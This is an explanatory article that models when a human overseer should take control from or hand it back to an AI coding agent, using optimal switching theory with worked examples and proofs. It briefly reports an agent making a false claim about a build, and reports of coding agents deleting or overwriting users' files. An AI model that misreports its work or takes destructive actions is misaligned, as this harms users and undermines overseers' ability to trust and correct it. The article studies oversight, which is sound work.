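# When an Overseer Should Override an AI Agent, as an Optimal Switching Problem

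## What is the overseer deciding, and what does each choice cost?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by reading files, running commands, checking the results and choosing the next step. An overseer is the person or system that watches the agent and can take control from it. An override, or takeover, moves control to a human or a fallback controller, and a handback returns it to the agent. Every switch has a drawback, and so does leaving a failing agent in control, so the overseer has to decide when to switch. Mathematicians and economists have studied such problems since the 1970s under the names impulse control and optimal switching, mostly for warehouses, mines and power stations.

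*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which this problem arises for a coding agent working on the Azure SDK for Java, a set of Microsoft code libraries. A little over five minutes in, the agent failed to read a script because the path it used had one directory too many, although its own earlier search had found the right location. Three minutes later, it reported that the build lacked a login step for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages, even though it had already inspected the source code that contains this step.

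An overseer who sees the failed read at minute 5.3 doesn't yet know what will happen at minute 8.4. The agent may read the error message and try the right path, in which case a takeover would waste a person's time, or it may continue with a mistaken understanding of the project. The overseer must decide whether to take over now or wait for another sign. If a human does step in, the overseer must also decide how long they should stay in control and what has to be true before the agent gets the task back.

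Waiting can give an agent time to do serious damage. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes a user's report that a coding assistant failed to create a folder, proceeded as if the folder existed, and overwrote all but one of the user's files while moving them. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that speed, an overseer who gave the agent two more minutes would have stepped in too late. Both are single users' accounts, so they don't show how often such things happen.

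### The terms of the problem

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the coding session, it includes the current files, the text in the agent's working context (including the wrong path, if it is still there) and who has control. In mode A the agent has control, and in mode H the human or fallback controller does. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The overseer's only actions are to leave control where it is or switch it, so "take over after any failed read, hand back once someone has found the file" is a complete policy, though it may be a poor one.

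A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state is known, how the task got there doesn't help predict what happens next. The modeler has to define the state so that this holds. Yan and colleagues compare two coding projects of equal quality, in one of which the agent has just made an incorrect claim. If the state records only quality, the model can't represent the difference in risk between the two projects. Their model therefore adds a memory of recent errors to the state.

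*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times its face value, so at γ = 0.99 a broken build 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one today. In an hour-long coding session, there seems to be little reason to treat harm as less important just because it comes later. It is more natural to read 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. Yan and colleagues instead add up undiscounted rewards to a fixed end time.

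A *stopping time* is a moment the overseer can recognise when it arrives, using only what has happened so far. "The first failed read" and "two minutes after the first failed read" are both stopping times. "The last moment before the agent makes its false claim about npm" is not, because nobody at minute 8.3 knows the claim is coming. Someone reading the log afterwards can say the overseer should have acted then, but a rule applied during the run can't use that moment.

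The *value function* V(s, m) is the best expected total that any policy can reach from state s in mode m:

$$V(s,m)=\max_{\text{policies}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,m_t)\;-\;K\sum_{j}\gamma^{\tau_j}\Big]$$

The reward for one step, r, is useful progress minus harm and running costs. The stopping times τ₁, τ₂, … are when control switches between the agent and the overseer, and K is the cost of one switch. Bayraktar and Egami (2007), in *On the One-Dimensional Optimal Switching Problem*, define the same quantity in continuous time, with no limit on the number of switches.

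### What goes into the bill

An overseer would have no reason to override an agent that did no harm. Harm enters through r while the agent has control, and it can be immediate or gradual. In the model of Yan and colleagues, a false claim about the project lowers quality immediately, as when someone has to redo work, whereas an invalid action pushes the agent's later recommendations off course and lowers quality gradually. The model also penalizes instability, so a steady project can score better than an erratic one with the same average quality.

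The *switching cost* K is the effort that each handoff takes. A person who takes over the Azure session has to read the log and work out which of the agent's statements to trust. When they hand control back, they have to tell the agent what they changed. A takeover followed by a handback uses 2K however short the stay, so the decision about when to take over depends on how long the human will keep control. Suppose K equals three minutes of work, and each step under human control is worth half a minute more than the same step under the agent. Someone who corrects the path in one step and hands straight back uses six minutes on the two handoffs and gains half a minute. Ignoring discounting, they would have to stay for twelve steps to break even.

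Yan and colleagues varied this fee in a simulated project, with a learned policy choosing how urgently to switch. When they doubled the fee, runs that began under the AI averaged 0.91 switches instead of 1.46, and the human's share of the time fell from 46% to 43%. Runs that began under the human averaged 0.66 switches instead of 2.01, and the human's share rose from 58% to 82%. A higher fee tends to leave control with whoever already has it, which doesn't help if the wrong party started with it. Oddly, halving the fee did not increase switching. They trained a separate policy for each setting, and their error bars leave out the variation between training runs, so the small differences deserve little weight.

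Human control also has a *running cost*, mostly the person's time, which accrues for as long as the human keeps the task. In the same simulation, raising the fixed part of this cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human's share of the time from 76% to 14% in runs that began under the AI, and errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. The policy was still following its objective, which assigned a lower cost to the extra errors than to the extra hours of human control. Much of the override decision therefore depends on how those two costs are set.

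Watching is a separate burden, which the overseer bears while the *agent* is in control. Claude Code used to ask its users by default to approve each command and file change, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts, and that among team and enterprise customers, those who use auto mode instead of reviewing manually ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These are a company's figures about its own product. Keen users may be more likely to turn on auto mode and also write more code, and the approval rate is high partly because most commands are harmless. Still, people do seem to watch less when they can. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development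 but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval and grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

Formal models tend to give little weight to the cost of monitoring. In Yan and colleagues' model, the human chooses a level of checking only in mode H, where that checking adds to the operating cost. Mode A has only a small automatic safeguard, and its operating cost does not depend on how much checking anyone does. The model also assumes that the overseer learns of each relevant error promptly, so it leaves out the time a real overseer spends waiting for that information.

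The remaining loss comes from interrupting work that was going well. The agent with the wrong path may have been one step from correcting it, and a takeover at that moment can throw away a sound plan or leave an edit half made. Yan and colleagues have no separate term for this loss, and measurements of it for AI agents are hard to find. A constant K cannot represent it, because the loss depends on when the interruption happens. The fee could instead vary with the state, as it does in Bayraktar and Egami's model, so that it is higher in the middle of an edit than between two tasks. They require only that the fees for switching and switching back add up to more than zero in every state. Without some such condition, an overseer could gain by repeatedly switching control back and forth.

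### Shutting down, correcting and taking turns

"Override" covers actions that are modeled with different mathematics. Deciding when to end a session for good, or when to permanently revoke the agent's access to a database, is an *optimal stopping* problem, because the overseer picks one moment to act and has nothing left to decide afterwards.

Often the overseer wants to repair the situation and let the agent go on. They might restore the files to an earlier version, or replace a wrong path in the agent's context with the right one. This is *impulse control*, in which each intervention moves the process to a new state at a cost, and the overseer chooses both when to intervene and how large a change to make (how far back to roll the files, for instance). Alain Bensoussan and Jacques-Louis Lions published their first notes on the theory in 1973. Lions (1974), in *Contrôle impulsionnel et équations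 quasi variationnelles*, begins with a manager who keeps a stock of goods and decides when to reorder and how much. Storage and shortages both cost money, and every order carries a fixed cost k > 0 whatever its size. Because of that fixed cost, only plans with finitely many orders are worth considering, and Lions derives the name "impulse" control from this. He starts with a known, steady demand but calls random demand the most important extension. For the overseer, random demand corresponds to an agent that makes mistakes at unpredictable times.

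When a human takes the task over, works on it for a while and gives it back, the problem is one of *optimal switching*. The overseer chooses a sequence of stopping times at which control changes hands, and between them the process runs under whichever controller is in charge. Djehiche, Hamadène and Popier (2009), in *A Finite Horizon Optimal Multiple Switching Problem*, class two-mode switching as a special case of impulse control. It fits because, if the mode (here, who is in charge) counts as part of the state, a switch is an impulse that changes only the mode. They also prove that if every switch costs at least some fixed positive amount, any plan with a positive probability of infinitely many switches before the deadline has an expected profit of minus infinity.

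Stopping and switching problems are also closely related. Bayraktar and Egami start with an overseer who cannot switch, then allow one switch, then two, and show that the values increase to the value of the problem with unlimited switches. Each stage is an ordinary stopping problem in which the reward for stopping is the value of being in the other mode, minus the switching fee. An overseer who treats a temporary takeover as a shutdown therefore undervalues it, because they leave out the option to hand control back.

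Emergencies fit the switching model less well, at least in Yan and colleagues' version. Their overseer sets the rate of switching, but the exact moment of a switch is random. At a rate of one per minute, the average wait is a minute, but there is an 18% chance that nobody has taken over after 103 seconds. Their model excludes immediate overrides for critical incidents, and a real system would need a separate stop button for such incidents.

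### Why a mine resembles an agent

Switching entered economics through mining. Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, modelled a mine whose owner watches the market price of the ore. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, explain that the mine in this model can be open, temporarily closed or abandoned. The owner pays to maintain a closed mine and can pay to reopen it. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that enters and leaves a market as the price fluctuates, and found that the firm should enter when the price rises to one threshold and leave when it falls to a lower one.

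The mine problem corresponds closely to the problem of overseeing an agent. The open mine corresponds to mode A, in which work gets done and losses are possible. The closed mine corresponds to mode H, with the human's running cost in place of upkeep, and abandoning the mine corresponds to shutting the agent down permanently. The costs of closing and reopening the mine correspond to the costs of takeover and handback. The mathematics uses only these correspondences and the decision common to both problems, in which someone watches an uncertain quantity and can change mode at a cost, knowing that the quantity may move back soon afterward.

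Moel and Tufano tested the theory on 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. Openings and closings followed gold prices, volatility and costs much as the theory predicts, and mines tended to stay in their current state. Owners also responded to factors outside the model, such as the performance of the firm's other businesses. Moel and Tufano caution that any reason for keeping a mine open can be rewritten as a high closing cost. Similarly, almost any pattern of overrides will look optimal if the analyst can choose K afterwards. An analyst can use the theory to recommend or fault a rule only if someone has estimated the costs independently.

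The comparison is weaker in other places. The gold price in these models does not depend on whether one mine is open, whereas a takeover changes the project itself, since the human writes different code and may catch errors that would have led to more. Switching theory can accommodate this, and Bayraktar and Egami let the process move differently in each mode. A harder problem is that an overseer cannot look up the probability that a coding agent has misunderstood a build, as a mine owner can look up the price of gold. An agent trained under a particular override rule may also come to behave differently because of it, as may the person who works alongside it, whereas a mine does not react to its owner.

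## How is the best override rule defined and proved optimal?

Nobody can find the value function V(s, m) by trying every policy. Suppose an agent can be in only two states and an overseer watches it for 100 steps. Each step has four combinations of state and mode, with a choice to make in each, so there are already 2⁴⁰⁰ possible rules. It is much easier to compare the two options at a single step, on the assumption that the overseer will act as well as possible from then on. This gives the switching equation:

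$$V(s,m)=\max\big\{\,r(s,m)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',m)],\;\;V(s,m')-K\,\big\}$$

The left side is the best total from state s with m in control. The first option inside the braces is to leave m in control. The overseer then collects this step's reward r(s, m), the project moves to a new state s′, and the best total from there is multiplied by γ. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over the possible new states, using the probabilities that apply while m is in control. The second option is to switch to the other mode, m′, which gives the best total available in that mode minus K. The state is still s because a switch takes no time in this model, so K has to account for whatever time a real handoff takes.

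An overseer who knew V would only have to compute these two numbers at each step and pick the larger. But V appears on both sides of the equation, so someone has to solve for V first.

The *intervention operator* M is a shorthand for the second option. It takes the function V and returns the value of intervening now, fee included, and acting optimally afterwards:

$$MV(s,m)=V(s,m')-K$$

MV can never exceed V, because switching now is one of the overseer's options. The states where MV = V make up the intervention region, where switching is optimal. The states where MV is smaller than V make up the continuation region, where the overseer should wait.

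M takes a different form when the intervention is a repair instead of a change of controller. *Optimal price management in retail energy markets* (Basei, 2019) studies a retailer who buys energy at a fluctuating wholesale price and pays a fixed cost c each time it changes the price to its customers. If x is the retailer's margin, MV(x) is the highest value of V(x + δ) − c over all changes δ in the margin. The retailer can move to any margin for the same fee, so when it changes its price, it chooses the margin where V is highest. Similarly, someone who can restore any earlier version of an agent's files for the same effort should pick the version with the highest value, however bad the present one is. When there are more than two modes, such as two agents and a human, Bayraktar and Egami define M as the highest value among the other modes after subtracting the fee for switching to each.

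### The equation in continuous time

Subtracting V from both sides of the switching equation gives

$$\max\big\{\,r(s,m)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',m)]-V(s,m),\;\;MV(s,m)-V(s,m)\,\big\}=0$$

Now let the steps get shorter and divide the first expression by the length of a step. In the limit, it becomes a rate, and the result is the *quasi-variational inequality*:

$$\max\big\{\,r(x,m)+\mathcal{L}_mV(x,m)-\rho V(x,m),\;\;MV(x,m)-V(x,m)\,\big\}=0$$

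Here ρ is the discount rate, and ℒₘV is the average rate at which V changes as the state moves with m in control. For a quantity that drifts at speed μ and fluctuates with volatility σ, this rate is μV′ + ½σ²V″. Neither expression in the braces may be positive, and at least one must be zero in every state. While the overseer waits, the reward rate plus the average rate of change in V equals the loss from discounting. In the intervention region, V equals MV, and waiting would be no better than intervening.

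The word "quasi" refers to M. The payoff for switching contains the unknown V, whereas the payoff for stopping in an ordinary stopping problem is a known function. Each mode has its own such condition, which contains the other mode's value function, so the conditions have to be solved together. Djehiche and colleagues call this a system with "inter-connected obstacles".

A project under an agent may run predictably for an hour until one bad command damages it, rather than drift and fluctuate smoothly. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) reviews processes of this type, which follow a fixed course between random jumps, and shows how to rewrite their impulse control problems as Markov decision processes.

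### An agent that can go astray

An example with invented numbers shows how to solve the equation. An agent's project is either sound or astray. Under the agent, a sound project earns 1 per step and then goes astray with probability 0.1, while an astray project loses 4 per step and never recovers. The human earns 0 per step, keeps a sound project sound, and restores an astray one with probability 0.5 per step. Each switch costs K = 1, and γ = 0.9.

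One way to solve such a problem is to guess the best choice in each of the four situations, solve the equations that follow, and check the guess. It seems sensible to take over when the project goes astray and hand back once it is sound. If that is right, then

$$\begin{aligned}V(\text{sound},A)&=1+0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(\text{sound},A)+0.1\,V(\text{astray},A)\,]\\V(\text{astray},A)&=V(\text{astray},H)-1\\V(\text{astray},H)&=0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{sound},H)+0.5\,V(\text{astray},H)\,]\\V(\text{sound},H)&=V(\text{sound},A)-1\end{aligned}$$

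The third line simplifies to V(astray, H) = (9/11) V(sound, H). Substituting everything into the first line leaves one unknown, and V(sound, A) comes out at 7.1875. The other three values follow from it. What remains is to check that the choice assumed in each situation really is the better one:

| Situation | Leave control where it is | Switch | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, agent in control | 1 + 0.9(0.9 × 7.1875 + 0.1 × 4.0625) = **7.1875** | 6.1875 − 1 = 5.1875 | 7.1875 |
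| Astray, agent in control | −4 + 0.9 × 4.0625 = −0.34375 | 5.0625 − 1 = **4.0625** | 4.0625 |
| Astray, human in control | 0.9(0.5 × 6.1875 + 0.5 × 5.0625) = **5.0625** | 4.0625 − 1 = 3.0625 | 5.0625 |
| Sound, human in control | 0.9 × 6.1875 = 5.56875 | 7.1875 − 1 = **6.1875** | 6.1875 |

The guess holds in all four cases. The gaps between the columns also show how much the overseer loses by acting late. With these numbers, taking over an astray project one step late loses about 4.41, which is about seven times the loss of 0.62 from handing back a sound project one step late.

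The best rule depends on the fee K. Under the same rule, V(sound, A) = (11 − 1.8K)/1.28. Once the project is sound again, the human can hand it back, which is worth V(sound, A) − K, or keep it forever, which is worth 0. Handing it back is better when K is below 25/7, or about 3.57.

Above that fee, the overseer should still take over an astray project but never return it. A permanent takeover costs K once and prevents a loss of 4 per step forever, which totals 40 after discounting, so it is worthwhile up to K = 40. Above 40, the overseer should never override. Within the middle range, when K is above about 11.1, V(sound, A) is negative, so it would have been better to give the project to the human at the start. Even then, taking a sound project away from the agent is not worth the fee.

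Handbacks therefore stop at a much lower fee than takeovers do. This is consistent with the simulations of Yan and colleagues, in which doubling the fee left the human doing far more of the work in runs that began with the human in control.

### Switching as two stopping problems

The switching equation looks one step ahead. Bayraktar and Egami prove a version that looks ahead to the next switch, however far away it is. In the notation used here, with a constant fee, it is

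$$V(x,m)=\sup_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^{\tau}e^{-\rho t}\,r(X_t,m)\,dt+e^{-\rho\tau}\big(V(X_\tau,m')-K\big)\Big]$$

In mode A, the overseer chooses a single stopping time τ. They collect the agent's rewards until τ, then receive a lump sum equal to the value of being in mode H minus the fee. Mode H has a stopping problem of the same form, with a lump sum that depends on the value of mode A. The two problems are called coupled because each depends on the other's solution. If one solution is known, the other problem becomes an ordinary stopping problem.

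The proof uses versions of the problem that allow at most n switches, and the example shows how quickly their values approach the value with no limit. When the project starts out sound and under the agent's control, with K = 1, the expected value is −13.68 if the overseer can never switch. One switch raises it to 4.79. A second adds nothing, because it would return the project to an agent that nobody could stop again. The value is 6.26 with three switches, 6.83 with five and 7.19 with no limit. Most of the benefit here therefore comes from being able to stop the agent once, and being able to hand the project back and take over again adds another 2.40.

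To derive the formula from these problems, let Vₙ be the value with at most n switches. Vₙ is the value of a stopping problem whose lump sum contains Vₙ₋₁. Since Vₙ₋₁ is at most V, replacing it with V cannot lower the result, so Vₙ is at most the right-hand side of the formula. Letting n grow gives the same bound for V. Conversely, the payoff of any stopping time with Vₙ₋₁ in the lump sum is at most Vₙ, and so at most V. Letting n grow again shows that its payoff with V in the lump sum is also at most V. The two sides are therefore equal.

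The same argument leads to a quick test for never switching control. Bayraktar and Egami show that the overseer should never switch if no single permanent switch, in either direction, would recover its fee from any state. In the example, a permanent takeover gains at most 40 − K and a permanent handback always loses, so the test gives the same cutoff of K = 40. If the test fails in just one direction, both kinds of switch may be part of the best rule. With K = 1, the best rule hands back control every time, even though a permanent handback would lose, because the overseer can take over again later.

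### Why no other rule can do better

The table shows that the four values solve the switching equation. A *verification theorem* is still needed to prove that no other rule does better, including rules that depend on how often the agent has failed or that switch at random. In discrete time, the theorem can be stated as follows.

Let W(s, m) be any bounded function that satisfies two inequalities for every state and mode:

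$$W(s,m)\ge r(s,m)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s',m)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad W(s,m)\ge W(s,m')-K$$

Then no policy has an expected total greater than W. If K is also positive and, in every state and mode, at least one of the inequalities is an equality, then W is the value function. It is then optimal to switch wherever the switching inequality is an equality and to wait everywhere else.

The proof follows an arbitrary policy through the task. The policy may be random and may use the whole history. At step t, let sₜ be the state, mₜ₋₁ the mode before any switches, mₜ the mode after them, and nₜ the number of switches.

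1. By the switching inequality, a single switch can raise W by at most the fee K. Applying the inequality nₜ times gives W(sₜ, mₜ₋₁) ≥ W(sₜ, mₜ) − Knₜ.

2. The waiting inequality then applies to the mode that the policy has chosen, so W(sₜ, mₜ) ≥ r(sₜ, mₜ) + γ𝔼[W(sₜ₊₁, mₜ)]. Combining this with the previous step gives W(sₜ, mₜ₋₁) ≥ r(sₜ, mₜ) − Knₜ + γ𝔼[W(sₜ₊₁, mₜ)].

3. Multiply by γᵗ, take averages and add up the results for steps 0 to T − 1. The W on the right at each step cancels the W on the left at the next, which leaves only the first and the last:

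$$W(s_0,m_{-1})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,m_t)-K n_t\big)\Big]+\gamma^T\,\mathbb{E}[W(s_T,m_{T-1})]$$

4. Let T grow. Because W is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, and what remains on the right is the policy's expected total. W is therefore at least as large as the total of any policy. (A policy whose expected fees are infinite has a total of minus infinity, so the bound holds for it as well.)

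5. Now follow the rule that W itself recommends. Every inequality above becomes an equality, so this rule earns exactly W. It never switches twice at the same moment, since W(s, m) = W(s, m′) − K means that mode m′ has the higher value by K, and switching back would lose 2K. No policy can beat W and this one reaches it, so W is the value function and the rule is optimal.

The four values in the table satisfy all of these conditions, so no overseer of this agent can achieve an expected value above 7.1875, even by using memory or randomising decisions.

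The theorem also exposes wrong guesses. Suppose somebody had guessed that the human should never hand back. With K = 1, that rule has values of 0 under the human, −1 for an astray project under the agent and 4.79 for a sound one. But handing back a sound project would then be worth 3.79, and the candidate has 0 there, so the switching inequality fails. Even a crude W is of some use, because the upper bound needs only the two inequalities. W = 10 everywhere satisfies both, so a rule that earns 7 is within 3 of the best possible before anyone has found the best. (Candidates that satisfy the conditions only approximately, as learned ones do, need a separate argument.)

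With a deadline, the solution can be constructed by working backwards from the last step, so there is no need to guess it. *Dynamic programming for discrete-time finite horizon optimal switching problems* (Martyr, 2018) does this for tasks with a fixed last step and no discounting, and proves a verification theorem. For the two-state agent with K = 2 and no discounting, this method gives a rule that depends on the time left. A sound project under the agent is worth 1 with one step to go, 1.7 with two and 2.33 with three. The human should therefore hand back a repaired project only if at least three steps remain, since otherwise the agent cannot earn back the fee.

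Martyr proves a similar theorem in continuous time, as do Djehiche and colleagues. Both let rewards depend on the whole history of random events, which is more general than the Markov assumption. But their overseer can only choose which stream of rewards to collect, not change the streams. That suits a power station facing market prices, but it leaves out a human who repairs the project. The proof above allows for repairs because the average in the waiting inequality uses the probabilities for whichever mode is in control.

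### What the proof needs

The waiting inequality contains an average over future states, so checking it requires knowing the probabilities. Suppose the agent in the example actually goes astray with probability 0.2 per step, not the assumed 0.1. The true value of a sound project under the agent is then about 5.07 instead of 7.19. But with K = 1, taking over when the project is astray and handing back when it is sound remains optimal until that probability reaches 0.5. An overseer with a rough estimate of the probability may therefore choose the right rule and still misjudge the agent's value.

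The overseer also has to observe the state. They can follow the rule "take over when the project goes astray" only if they can tell when that happens, and in the Azure session the failed read at minute 5.3 was not enough to tell. The proof still works if the state is something the overseer knows, such as their probability that the project is astray, but the problem is then larger and has different values.

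If the switching costs of a takeover and a handback added up to less than zero, no W could satisfy the switching inequality in both directions. A positive sum guarantees that the recommended rule never switches back immediately. Martyr allows an individual cost to be negative, provided that every indirect route through other modes costs more than the direct switch and every round trip has a positive total cost. For example, a handback might have a negative cost if it frees a person for work worth more than the effort of the handoff.

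Without boundedness, the switching equation can have false solutions. Suppose the state includes a counter n of the steps so far, and add 0.9⁻ⁿ to all four values in the example. This extra term is the same in both modes and grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step, which exactly cancels the discount, so the new function still satisfies the equation even though it is 1 too high at n = 0. The proof fails for this function only at the fourth step, where the leftover term no longer shrinks to zero. When rewards are unbounded, as in many continuous models, a growth bound rules out false solutions instead. Bayraktar and Egami assume that rewards and fees grow at most in proportion to the state and that the discount rate is large enough, which keeps the value function within a similar bound.

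In continuous time, a candidate must also satisfy a condition called *smooth fit*. The candidate usually consists of two formulas joined at the level where the overseer switches, and smooth fit requires their slopes to agree there. If the level is slightly wrong, the value of the resulting rule still has no gap at that point, but the slopes differ and the graph has a corner. Smooth fit therefore gives the extra equation that determines the level. The proof also needs it, because Itô's formula, the chain rule for randomly moving quantities, replaces the cancelling sum in the third step, and a corner would add a term to it every time the process passed through.

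### Proving that the thresholds exist

Smooth fit gives equations for the switching levels, but one must still prove that they have a solution. Basei guesses a formula with five unknowns (two thresholds, the level to return to and two coefficients), proves that exactly one set of values satisfies the equations, and then applies the verification theorem. This works only if the fee is below a certain bound, because a larger fee would put the thresholds outside the range where the guessed formula is valid.

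The difficulty is greater when the mode changes how the state moves. Bayraktar and Egami allow for this in their coupled stopping result but drop it when they derive explicit solutions. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, keep it throughout. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a quantity that fluctuates randomly while something pulls it back towards a fixed level. In their model the controller chooses between two such levels:

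$$dX_t=\theta(\mu_t-X_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t,\qquad \mu_t\in\{\mu_\ell,\mu_h\},\quad \mu_\ell<\mu_h$$

Here θ is the strength of the pull, and B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Revenue is r times X when X is positive and zero otherwise. The high mode has an extra running cost c. Switching up costs K_h, and switching down costs K_ℓ. Xia and Yao have advertising in mind, where X is the public's goodwill towards a product. For an overseer, X could be the quality of a project, which tends towards a higher level under a human, who costs more per hour than the agent.

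They first compare staying in the high mode forever with staying in the low mode forever. With a discount rate of β, the advantage of the high mode runs from −c/β, when X is so low that there will be no revenue for a long time either way, up to

$$\frac{r\theta(\mu_h-\mu_\ell)}{\beta(\beta+\theta)}-\frac{c}{\beta}$$

when X is very high. The optimal policy depends on where the fees lie relative to this range. Suppose r = θ = μ_h − μ_ℓ = 1, β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, so that the advantage runs from −5 to about 4.1. If both fees are 2, the controller should switch in both directions, at two different thresholds. If both are 4.5, only switching down can pay, and if both are 6, the controller should stay in the initial mode forever. The order is the same as in the two-state example, with two-way switching at low fees, one-way switching at moderate fees and none at high ones. (There are two more cases,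 in which only switching up pays or the low mode is always better.)

The shortcut of comparing permanent modes works for this model but not in general. In the two-state example, permanent human control beats permanent agent control by 13.68 when the project is sound and by 40 when it is astray. Both numbers are far above a fee of 1, so the shortcut would lead to the wrong conclusion that the human should never hand control back.

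In the two-way case, let D(x) be the value of being in the high mode minus the value of being in the low mode. D must rise from −K_ℓ at the lower threshold d to K_h at the upper threshold u, and smooth fit requires it to be flat at both ends. These conditions give four equations for four unknowns, which are the two thresholds and two coefficients in the formula for D. Xia and Yao prove that there is exactly one solution by first showing that, for the relevant coefficients, the slope of D is positive on a single interval. The area under the slope on that interval is the total rise in D, so it must equal K_ℓ + K_h. The pairs of coefficients that give this area form a curve, along which the value of D at the lower end of the interval moves steadily in one direction. That value equals −K_ℓ at exactly one point on the curve, and because D rises by K_ℓ + K_h, its value at the upper end there must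 be K_h.

Once the thresholds are fixed, the verification argument closely follows the discrete proof. A pair of inequalities covers waiting in the two modes, and the condition −K_ℓ ≤ D(x) ≤ K_h covers switching in both directions. The argument applies Itô's formula between switches. The leftover term vanishes because the candidate grows no faster than x² and the average of X² stays below a fixed bound whatever the controller does.

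An overseer can use this method but should not copy the thresholds. In Xia and Yao's solution, the controller switches to the expensive mode when X is high and leaves it when X is low. Applied to an agent, this rule would have the human take over healthy projects and leave failing ones alone. The rule works this way because, under the revenue function, a very bad project earns nothing but does no further damage. If every unit of X below zero did harm and nothing were gained above zero, the human's advantage would be greatest on the worst projects. The verification inequalities would keep the same form with this new reward, but the existence of suitable thresholds would need a new proof.

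## Why is the rule often a pair of thresholds, and when is it not?

An overseer rarely gets to see that a project is simply sound or astray. More often they watch a number that moves up and down, such as an estimated chance that the agent has misread the project. Let x be a number of this kind, with higher values meaning more risk, and let

$$D(x)=V(x,H)-V(x,A)$$

be the value of having the human in control minus the value of having the agent in control. D always lies between −K and K, because an overseer in the worse mode could pay K to leave it. By the switching equation, the overseer should take over where D(x) = K, hand back where D(x) = −K, and otherwise leave control where it is.

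If human control becomes more valuable as risk rises, D increases with x and reaches −K at a lower x than it reaches K. The best rule is then a pair of thresholds. The overseer takes over when x rises to the upper threshold and hands back control when x falls to the lower one. In the *hysteresis band* between them, control stays with whoever has it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 works the same way.

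*A Direct Method for Solving Optimal Switching Problems of One-Dimensional Diffusions* (Egami, 2007) explains why the rule uses thresholds. If x moves continuously and randomly, and only its present value matters for its future, the best moment to switch is when x leaves some interval. The overseer therefore only needs to know the ends of that interval.

The two thresholds cannot coincide if the fee is positive, because D would have to equal both K and −K at the shared threshold. In practice, a single threshold would let noise trigger repeated switches. Suppose x starts at the threshold and changes by an independent, normally distributed amount between checks. An overseer who checks once a minute for an hour would switch control about 4 times on average, and one who checks every second would switch about 38 times. The number of switches grows roughly with the square root of the number of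 checks, so the total fee would grow without limit as checks became more frequent.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (*LazyDAgger*, 2021) compared the two designs on a robot arm that smooths and folds fabric. Both systems call a human when a trained classifier predicts that the robot's next action would differ too much from the human's. The older system, SafeDAgger, returns control to the robot when the prediction falls below that same threshold. LazyDAgger waits until the actual difference, which it can measure while the human is acting, falls below a lower threshold. In ten trials each, LazyDAgger averaged 2.1 switches per trial and succeeded eight times, while SafeDAgger averaged 5.3 and succeeded twice. Ten trials is not many, and LazyDAgger also replaced a prediction with a measurement, so the second threshold may not explain all of the improvement.

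Longer interventions also took more human work, with 43 human actions compared with 34. LazyDAgger still used less of the human's time if each switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In two of three simulated walking tasks, where the robots were still learning, the break-even point was much higher, at 4.3 and 7.6 actions. A single threshold may therefore be better when switching takes very little time.

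### How wide should the band be?

The thresholds can be found exactly in one case. Let x now be the human's advantage per hour over the agent, minus the cost of the human's time. Suppose x follows Brownian motion with volatility σ and moves the same way whoever is in control, and the overseer does not discount the future. By symmetry, the overseer takes over when x rises to some level h and hands back control when x falls to −h.

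To find D, imagine two copies of the same project, one starting with the human in control and the other with the agent. They differ only until x first reaches h or −h. At h the second copy pays K and joins the first in mode H, so D(h) = K. At −h the first copy pays K and joins the second in mode A, so D(−h) = −K. Until then, the first copy earns x more per hour. D therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}D''(x)+x=0,\qquad D(h)=K,\qquad D'(h)=0,$$

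where the last condition is smooth fit. The solutions that are symmetric about zero have the form

$$D(x)=Cx-\frac{x^3}{3\sigma^2}.$$

Smooth fit gives C = h²/σ². Substituting this into D(h) = K gives 2h³/(3σ²) = K, so

$$h=\left(\frac{3K\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose we measure value in hours of work, so that x = 0.5 means an hour of human control is worth half an hour more than an hour of agent control. Let σ = 1, so x typically moves by about 1 in an hour. A fee of 40 minutes (K = 2/3) gives h = 1, and a fee of five minutes (K = 1/12) gives h = 0.5, so cutting the fee to an eighth only halves the band. Because the cube root rises steeply near zero, even a fee of 0.3 seconds gives h = 0.05, or three minutes of work per hour.

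These bands also make takeovers long. With the five-minute fee, half of all takeovers would last more than 2.2 hours, because x has to fall from 0.5 to −0.5 before the human hands back control. For part of that time, the agent would do better work than the human, but not by enough to justify the handback.

The band also widens with σ. When the risk is more volatile, an advantage that appears quickly can also vanish quickly, leaving little benefit to justify the fee. The overseer should therefore wait for a larger advantage rather than react sooner.

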